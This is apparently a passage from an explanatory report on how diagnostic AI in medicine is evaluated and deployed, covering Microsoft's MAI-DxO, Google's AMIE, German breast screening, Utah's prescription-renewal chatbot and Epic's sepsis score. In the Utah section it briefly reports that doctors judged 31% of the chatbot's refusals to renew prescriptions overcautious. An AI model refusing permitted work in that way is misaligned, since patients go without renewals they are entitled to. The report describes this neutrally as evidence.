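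2. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities, while "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" argues against expensive tests that would add little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for invalid test names and inconsistencies.
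3. After a debate, the panel chooses one action: to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.
4. A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the answer. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific request and refuses vague ones. If the file lacks the result, it invents one that fits the rest of the case.
5. The software adds up the cost, charging $300 for each visit and taking the price of each test from the 2023 list of a large American health system.
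6. A third model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

The Gatekeeper invents answers when information is unavailable because its original reply, "Not Available", revealed that the question was off track. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues tested similar gatekeepers built on other models and likewise found that knowing the diagnosis barely affected the laboratory results the gatekeepers produced. However, the invented results kept only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real ones. In an exploratory analysis, gatekeepers could still raise the scores of models that relied on laboratory results, so it is not fully settled whether they give models an unfair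 advantage.

This design can expose a model's tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early, which case puzzles hide. Nori and colleagues describe a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right answer for $795. *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (Rao and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem of settling too early. M3 Global Research cites that paper and the one in *Science* when reporting a consensus that AI should support clinicians, not replace them.

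In Microsoft's newer results, published in *Science* in October 2026, the panel improved accuracy less than the publicity for MAI-DxO might suggest. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right at about $8,400 per case. The panel added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

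GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is an exception to the pattern of stronger models gaining less from the panel. Inc. Russia reports that the panel raised its score on the hard cases from 72% to almost 87%. Without the panel, it did worse on those cases than GPT-5. On emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without the panel. A hospital that wants to repeat a published result needs to know the model, the prompt and the kind of patient, because "MAI-DxO" covers many combinations.

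*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which does not come from Microsoft, tests newer models on 10,000 cases covering 19 diseases. The model can request a section of the history or an examination of one part of the body. Larger models scored 82–88%, while a small one, Qwen3.5 2B, scored 51.3%. Most models did worse this way than when they received all the information at once. The results suggest that models can also score well on this kind of task outside Microsoft's test. However, the study compares models only with each other, so it cannot support a claim about doctors. The cases also come from discharge summaries, and a clinician chose diseases that the available tools could diagnose.

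### "Four times as accurate"

When Microsoft announced its first results, Mikhail (2025) reported in Fortune, in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, that the company put its system's accuracy at four times that of doctors. That ratio matches the figures in the 2025 paper, where MAI-DxO with o3 solved 79.9% of the cases and the doctors solved 19.9%.

The doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. Most would normally send patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues agree that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases, and ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. The answer depends on where the system will be used. A remote clinic with one generalist might learn something from this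 comparison, but a university hospital would need a comparison with its specialists, and neither the 2025 study nor the 2026 one included specialists.

Microsoft also barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources. This was reasonable, since they could have found the published solutions online, but it took away tools that doctors use every day. They also had no colleagues to consult. The 2026 study let doctors use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports accuracy of 83.2% for the system and 36.1% for the generalists, which makes the system 2.3 times as accurate. The reference materials probably explain much of the change from the earlier study, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

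The lead was smaller again on more ordinary patients. The 2026 study added 325 emergency cases, on which the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The table shows these comparisons and the one at Beth Israel, for which it uses the average of the two doctors' scores.

| Comparison | AI | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, hard cases, doctors without references (2025) | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 |
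| MAI-DxO, hard cases, doctors with references (2026) | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases (2026) | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |
| o1, Beth Israel records at triage | 67.1% | 52.7% | 1.3 |
| o1, Beth Israel records at admission | 81.6% | 74.3% | 1.1 |

The rows differ in their models, doctors and scoring, so the falling ratio doesn't measure the effect of any one of them. For instance, o1 is older than the models in the 2026 study, and a newer model might have a larger lead on the Beth Israel records. But the "four times" figure clearly comes from one unusual test, so it doesn't show how models compare with doctors in general.

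Even the 325 emergency cases, which come from MIMIC-IV, are not typical of an emergency department. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the set includes only admitted patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unchecked cases contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on some of them, and a gap of a few points between two systems would mean little. The 33-point gap between the system and the doctors is too large to dismiss for this reason.

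Nori and colleagues point out that the hard cases include no healthy patients, so the test could not measure false positives. A system that sent most people with an ordinary headache for a brain scan could still do well on it.

Microsoft's cost claims need the same care. In 2025 it advertised 85.5% accuracy and a 20% saving compared with the doctors, but the two figures came from different settings of the system. The setting that saved 20% was 79.9% accurate and cost about $2,400 per case, against the doctors' $2,963. Reaching 85.5% accuracy cost $7,184 per case, more than twice what the doctors spent. For the 2026 study, Microsoft puts the system's test costs at one-half to one-third of the doctors', according to IBTimes UK. These figures are estimates from price lists, and no hospital has yet achieved the savings.

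Everyone who wrote the 2025 paper worked for Microsoft AI, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Microsoft AI promoted the paper in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a title that goes well beyond the evidence. The Boston study of o1 had public, university and foundation funding, but one author worked for Microsoft and Rodman was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Such ties are a reason to look for a replication in which independent researchers chose the cases and recruited the doctors, but they are not proof that the numbers are wrong.

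### Live patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has come closest to use in normal care. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at a Beth Israel primary care clinic between April and November 2025 and published the study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in *The Lancet* in October 2026. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency appointments described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked questions, suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment and wrote a summary for the clinic. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it.

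Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's record and determined the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%.

To compare AMIE with the clinic, the researchers cut both sides' lists of diagnoses to the same length and put the treatment plans into a standard format. Three doctors then rated each pair without knowing which was which. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the clinic's plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective.

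This result does not show that the model diagnoses as well as doctors. The researchers tested for a difference rather than for non-inferiority, and with 98 patients they could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison group also included clinicians who were not fully qualified doctors. Of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with senior doctors, 26 with doctors in training and 12 with nurse practitioners.

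The clinicians' diagnoses were also not independent of AMIE's, because the clinicians could read its chat and suggested diagnoses before the appointment. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that they did so in 44 of the 60 cases for which they returned a questionnaire, and that in 25 they thought it might have changed their approach. Some of AMIE's suggestions may therefore have made it into the clinicians' own lists. They may also have affected the reference standard, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. If a clinician accepted AMIE's suggestion and the patient simply got better, the suggestion would count as correct. But the clinicians had the medical record and could examine the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. The study can't separate these effects.

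The study's patients were also easier to deal with than a typical clinic's. The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and required patients to speak English as their main language and have a device other than a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants tended to be younger.

Live patients did reveal problems that a written case cannot. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they recorded one hallucination (a statement with no basis in fact) and clarified clinical points in five other chats. One clinician worried that a patient had become anxious because AMIE's list mentioned lymphoma. Adding one more disease to the list in a case puzzle carries no penalty and may improve the score, but a patient who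 reads the list may spend five days worrying about it.

Microsoft now plans a study of MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel. Those who consent will use the system alongside their standard care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. Beth Israel also supplied the emergency records for the o1 study and the clinic for the AMIE study, so a comparison at an ordinary hospital that had no part in developing these systems would probably be more informative.

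## Choosing how much of the decision the system takes

A hospital that accepts the evidence for a system still has to decide how much of the work to hand over. Even if it calls the system a support tool, it has to decide whether a doctor reads every case and when the doctor sees the system's output. The table lists seven arrangements, roughly in order of how much the system decides.

| What the system does | What the doctor still does | Errors that someone can still catch | Doctor's time saved | Main argument for it |
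|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks after the doctor has read | Reads every case and looks again where the system disagrees | The doctor's misses, if the system flags them, and the system's false alarms | None, and second looks add some | The doctor forms an opinion first |
| Shows its findings while the doctor reads | Reads every case with the system's marks on screen | Either side's errors, unless the doctor just follows the marks | Varies | The marks draw attention to faint abnormalities |
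| Orders the queue | Reads every case, likely emergencies first | All misreadings, though a patient ranked too low waits longer | None | Urgent patients get treatment sooner |
| Decides which cases get one reader or two | Reads every case at least once | The system's misses, but no colleague checks a single reader | Up to half the readings | Second readings go to the riskiest cases |
| Clears normal cases unread | Reads the rest | Misses among cleared cases, only through audits or later symptoms | All the time those cases took | Most screening scans are normal |
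| Takes the history and drafts a plan | Reviews, corrects and signs the draft later | Errors visible in the record, but not questions the system failed to ask | Most of the interview and the writing-up | One doctor can oversee many consultations |
| Decides alone | Sees the patients whom the system refers | False alarms at the referral, and misses only through audits or later symptoms | All of it, for cases the system settles | Patients can have a test where there is no specialist |

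The order is rough, because a doctor who signs a drafted plan still approves every case, while nobody looks at a scan the software has cleared. Letting the software clear scans that nobody reads is the biggest step, because a tumour it misses may not be found until symptoms appear.

Reordering the queue carries less risk, but it helps only where scans have to wait. AuntMinnie's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the usual examples of urgent cases, which are strokes, clots in the lungs and bleeding. In a department with a long backlog, a stroke patient whom the software ranks too low may wait longer than before.

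### A worked example from German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI labelled probably normal scans and ran a check after the doctor's reading. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

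The software, Vara MG, adds two features to this routine:

1. **The normal tag.** A model that the developers tuned for high sensitivity looks for examinations with almost nothing suspicious in them. The software marks these "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before the reading.
2. **The safety net.** A second model, tuned for high specificity, picks out the most suspicious examinations. The radiologist first reads the images without help. If the radiologist calls such an examination unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it.

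The developers set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal tag and about 1.5% would trigger the safety net. The software gives no assessment of the rest.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that the programme would otherwise have missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

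The headline result is that radiologists using the software found 17.6% more cancers without recalling more women. That result depends on a statistical adjustment:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
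| Share of recalled women with cancer, as counted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This moved cancers into the comparison group. Some pairs of radiologists also used the AI viewer far more than others. The researchers dropped their original analysis plan and reweighted the data to account for the tag and for which radiologists read each examination.

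After reweighting, the interval for the rise in detection runs from 5.7% to 30.8%, and the interval for recalls runs from a 6.5% fall to a 1.7% rise, so recalls may not have changed. The method is reasonable, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no remaining difference. But that check had a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so it can't rule out a modest bias. A hospital can be more confident in the rise in detection than in the unchanged recall rate, because only the rise in detection also appears in the raw counts. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which sells the software.

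More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Leaving the normal scans unread

PRAIM's radiologists read every scan, but they spent a median of only 16 seconds on those tagged normal, compared with 30 on scans without a label and 99 on those that triggered the safety net. PRAIM could not time the readings done without AI, so it doesn't show how much time the tag saved. Radiologists probably read obviously normal scans quickly even without the tag.

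Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving all the scans tagged normal unread would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm and missed 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 women with that tag. Twenty is a minimum, because it excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists might also read the remaining scans differently, because cancer would be more than twice as common among them.

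The higher detection in this calculation comes from the safety net. A programme could adopt the safety net alone, have its radiologists read everything else as before, and still detect the 20 cancers. The reason to let the system clear scans without a radiologist reading them is therefore to save radiologists' time and avoid false alarms, which matters a great deal to a programme that can't fill its posts.

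In other screening studies, a doctor still reads every scan, and the time saved comes from cutting the second reading. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one doctor read the scans that the software scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of the two radiologists with software. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

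*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the same replacement in Britain, using Google's system on stored mammograms. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The time saving was less than half, presumably because a doctor still has to settle disagreements between the software and the remaining reader.

If reducing missed cancers matters more than reducing workload, a screening programme can add the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this arrangement at six German sites. The arrangement saves no reading time, but two doctors still read every scan.

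### Drafting a plan for a doctor to sign

In a consultation, the equivalent of a later check is to have a language model interview the patient and a doctor then approve its conclusions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's conversational system, AMIE, built to work this way. The system took the patient's history but could not give individual medical advice. It then wrote a case summary, a list of diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor edited these and decided what to send.

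The researchers tested the system on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Raters preferred its interviews and drafts to those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction. The restriction probably hurt the human clinicians more, because they normally advise patients as they talk to them. The supervising doctors spent less time per case than doctors in earlier work had spent on full consultations.

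The later study with 100 real patients in Boston did not test this arrangement, because Brodeur and colleagues stored AMIE's treatment plans for research and showed them to neither the patients nor their clinicians. The doctor supervising each chat also talked to the patient afterwards, so the study took up doctors' time instead of saving it. It is still unknown whether a doctor reading a well-written draft would notice that the system had not asked about chest pain.

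### Systems that act alone

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in the country to give a result without a doctor interpreting it. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both retinas of a patient with diabetes. The result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. The FDA's decision drew on a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, in which the software had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 90%.

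Gulshan's network scored higher on stored photographs, but the case for letting IDx-DR act alone doesn't depend on beating specialists, because diabetic eye disease usually develops over years and the next test may catch a miss. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination and would otherwise have no test. The authorisation covers only adults not already diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, and the software does not check for other eye conditions. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has also cleared competitors. In July 2026, American officials proposed moving retinal AI for diabetic eye disease into a new Medicare payment category (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

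Clearing chest X-rays is harder, because the software has to rule out every important abnormality instead of one disease. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification for this in 2022. It issues a report by itself only when it classes an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested software that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist, using stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have spared the radiologists about 8% of their X-rays. The saving was small because the threshold was very cautious and 72% of the patients had something wrong. It should be larger where most patients are healthy.

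In England, some hospitals use DERM, made by Skin Analytics, for patients whom a family doctor has referred urgently with a suspicious mole or patch of skin. A member of staff photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the software either clears it as harmless or sends the case to a dermatologist. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and technology, said that hospitals could use it for three years while researchers gather more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin. Staff choose which lesion to photograph, so a melanoma elsewhere on the body can go unseen.

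### Utah's plan to withdraw the doctor in stages

In January 2026 Utah announced that a chatbot from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. The scheme is a rare public attempt to set out when a doctor may stop checking the system's decisions, although it covers renewals, not diagnosis.

A patient proves their identity and names the drug they want renewed. The chatbot confirms the earlier prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects and changes in health, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It handles renewals of about 190 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances.

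Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions works as a support tool for now, although the first reports made it sound more autonomous. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and the AI would handle later ones alone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out a slower plan. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews it soon afterwards, and in phase three, doctors check a random sample. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described doctors approving every renewal.

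Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information before approving. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

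The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overcautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. Figures from the cautious version would no longer apply after that change, because the threshold for approval would be different.

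Doctors' organisations object to the later phases. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a suspension. The state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every case. The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

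About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Doctors were reviewing every renewal and could stop bad ones, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence about the safety of phase three.

Utah added three more pilots in October 2026. One lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams to new patients from photographs of their faces. According to Holland & Knight, the app can move to lighter review only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a "hard stop", a reason why the patient should not have the drug. The second condition is stricter the more hard stops the app encounters. If it misses none in 100, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about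 3,000 hard stops without a miss.

### Splitting the cases

In an editorial in the journal *Radiology* (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025), Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and cardiologist Eric Topol argue that doctors and AI systems should stop working on the same cases. Their main reason is that radiologists often use AI output badly. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer to wrong suggestions and sometimes dismiss right ones. So a doctor using an accurate system can do worse than the system alone.

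The editorial proposes two ways to divide the work by task. The system can prepare the background for the radiologist to interpret, or the radiologist can interpret the scan and the system can write the report. The two men prefer to divide the work by case, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. The system would handle clear cases alone, radiologists would take the complex ones, and radiologists and the system would work together on the rest.

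PRAIM partly supports them. On scans tagged normal, radiologists made about 95 recalls for each cancer they found, so their reading added little. But radiologists and the software found the 204 safety-net cancers by working on the same scans, with the radiologist reading first. Sharing a case can evidently work if the doctor commits to an opinion before seeing the software's output.

The American College of Radiology and the RSNA took the opposing view in a 2020 letter to the FDA, saying the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous radiology AI without more rigorous testing and closer monitoring after sale. The evidence for breast screening has improved a great deal since then, but the concern about monitoring still holds. When British screening services ran Google's system on live cases, the images differed from the earlier ones and the researchers had to reset the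 threshold. A badly set threshold mostly wastes doctors' time if they read every scan, but it can send women with cancer home if the software clears scans alone.

Splitting the cases also depends on how reliably the software identifies the clear ones. If it misclassifies a case with high confidence, nobody reads that case. The arrangement therefore suits breast screening, where the images serve one main purpose, better than abdominal CT, where radiologists look for many diseases at once.

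### Devices on the market and radiologists in work

As of early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Cardiology was second, with around a tenth. Nearly all of the cleared devices support a clinician, and many only draft reports or flag urgent scans. The total is a poor measure of progress in diagnosis because a manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

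In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "People should stop training radiologists now" (quoted in Kawthalkar, *Should I have become a radiologist?*). He expected deep learning to do better than radiologists within five years. It now does on a few narrow tasks, though this took somewhat longer than he predicted. His advice about training was wrong, because the number of radiologists has kept growing. Knowable Magazine cites a projected rise of at least 26% over the next three decades, or a little under 1% a year.

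The main reason is that doctors keep ordering more scans. Cynthia Keen reports that Nancy Pham, a radiologist at Stanford, told the RSNA's 2025 meeting that imaging volume is growing faster than the supply of radiologists worldwide. Suppose mammograms take up a tenth of a radiologist's day and software spares the radiologist from reading 57% of them. That frees about 6% of the day, but if the number of scans grows by 3% a year, the extra work uses up the saving in two years. Faster reading can also increase demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back quickly, as happened when hospitals moved from film to digital images.

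Hinton's argument also assumed that radiologists only read images, but they also advise other doctors and perform biopsies. Even so, the numbers may not keep rising. If software becomes able to read a whole scan, a thirty-year projection will be weak evidence about demand, and regulators' willingness to let the software clear cases alone will matter more than it does today.

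## Checking the system at the hospital that will use it

After a hospital chooses a role for a system, it still has to find out how well the system works on the hospital's own patients. It can run the software on stored cases, and then on live ones with the results hidden from staff, before anyone relies on the output. Health systems commonly skip these checks for tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The best-known of these tools was much less accurate than its maker had stated.

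### The Epic sepsis score

Epic Systems supplies the health-record software in about half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a score that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record, and hundreds of hospitals started using it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* that Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

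According to a summary from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the score missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) at the alert threshold the researchers used, yet it still sent alerts on 18% of patients. Those figures imply that an alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis only from 7% to about 12%.

Epic's calculations were correct, but it had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition, as one of them explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The team also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. This exclusion matters because the score used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise it by ordering antibiotics.

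In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had tuned the model this way.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
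|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the system detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic states an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, which is close to these results. The old version did worse at all four sites. But a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold, even after tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected far fewer than 60% of its cases. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

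### Starting with past cases

A hospital can find such problems before launch if it works in this order:

1. Run the system on past cases and compare the results with the maker's figures, overall and for each patient group and scanner.
2. Choose a threshold that suits the local prevalence and the available staff.
3. Write down which results would stop the rollout.
4. Run the system silently alongside live care at that threshold.
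5. Launch it and keep measuring.

The past cases should be consecutive patients from a recent period, including the difficult ones. The software should receive only what was in each patient's record when it would have run. The cases are worth scoring by both the hospital's definition of the disease and the maker's. If the system does well by the maker's definition but badly by the hospital's, the gap probably comes from the difference in definitions rather than from the local patients.

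The hospital also has to count alerts the same way the maker does. Epic's software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each hospital stay once in their 2026 study, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis.

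Hospitals should also count the patients who never get a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis by then, and the study left them out. The score's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining 70%, so it gave warning of only about 42% of all cases.

A system can do badly on one scanner or one group of patients even when its overall results are good, but checking for this takes a lot of cases. Suppose the system finds 80 of 100 patients with a disease. Its true sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. If 20 of those patients were scanned on an older machine and the system found 16 of them, its sensitivity on that machine could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To get enough cases, a small hospital may need to use several years of records or run a joint test with neighbouring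 hospitals.

The 2026 sepsis study found no sign that the score did unusually badly for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity. However, the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the test would leave out those cases and could fail to show that the score works less well for that group.

### Choosing a threshold that staff can keep up with

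Take an invented hospital where a sepsis score covers 250 new patients a day, of whom 4%, or 10, have sepsis. The software sends at most one alert per patient, and a nurse needs 15 minutes to answer it. The past cases give these results at two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Sepsis cases found per day | 6 | 8 |
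| Sepsis cases missed per day | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms per day | 12 | 36 |
| Alerts per day | 18 | 44 |
| Nursing time per day | 4.5 hours | 11 hours |

With the lower threshold, the system finds two more cases a day and takes another 6.5 hours of nurses' time, or a little over three hours for each extra case. Between 7% and 12% of patients with sepsis died in hospital at the four health systems in the 2026 study, so the extra time looks well spent if the hospital has enough nurses.

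Suppose, though, that the nurses have only six hours a day for alerts, enough to answer 24. At the higher threshold, they answer all 18 alerts and reach six patients with sepsis. At the lower threshold, they answer 24 of the 44, and if they answer them in the order they arrive, they reach only about four, so the more sensitive setting finds fewer cases. Nurses could answer the highest scores first, but alerts arrive throughout the day, and they can't know whether a higher score is coming.

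Local prevalence also matters. If only 2% of the patients had sepsis, the lower threshold would still produce about 41 alerts a day but would find just one more case than the higher threshold.

Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that doing this for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but that the remaining alerts would be no more likely to be correct. A hospital may also have limited freedom to adjust a product. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a 2026 framework, recommends recalibrating software locally only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

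### Deciding in advance what would stop the rollout

The hospital should write down its rule for stopping before live testing starts. By then it may have signed a contract and trained its staff, and people will be tempted to explain away a disappointing result. The invented hospital, using the higher threshold, might decide to stop if sensitivity falls below 50%, if alerts average more than 24 a day (the most its nurses can answer), or if more than a tenth of patients get no score.

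The test also has to last long enough for the rule to give a reliable result. A month at this hospital would include about 300 cases of sepsis, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about six percentage points. A hospital with one case a day would need most of a year for the same precision.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the system processes data from current patients, but the people caring for them don't see the output. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of evidence on local performance a major gap and argue for silent trials to fill it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for running one. McCradden leads a project that is developing guidelines, and she told Adelaide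 University that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

A silent trial shows whether data reach the software in time and how often the software fails. Stored cases can't show this reliably. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran chest X-ray software this way in the British health service and used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. But *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 guide, points out that a silent trial can't show whether the software saves time, because nobody uses the output.

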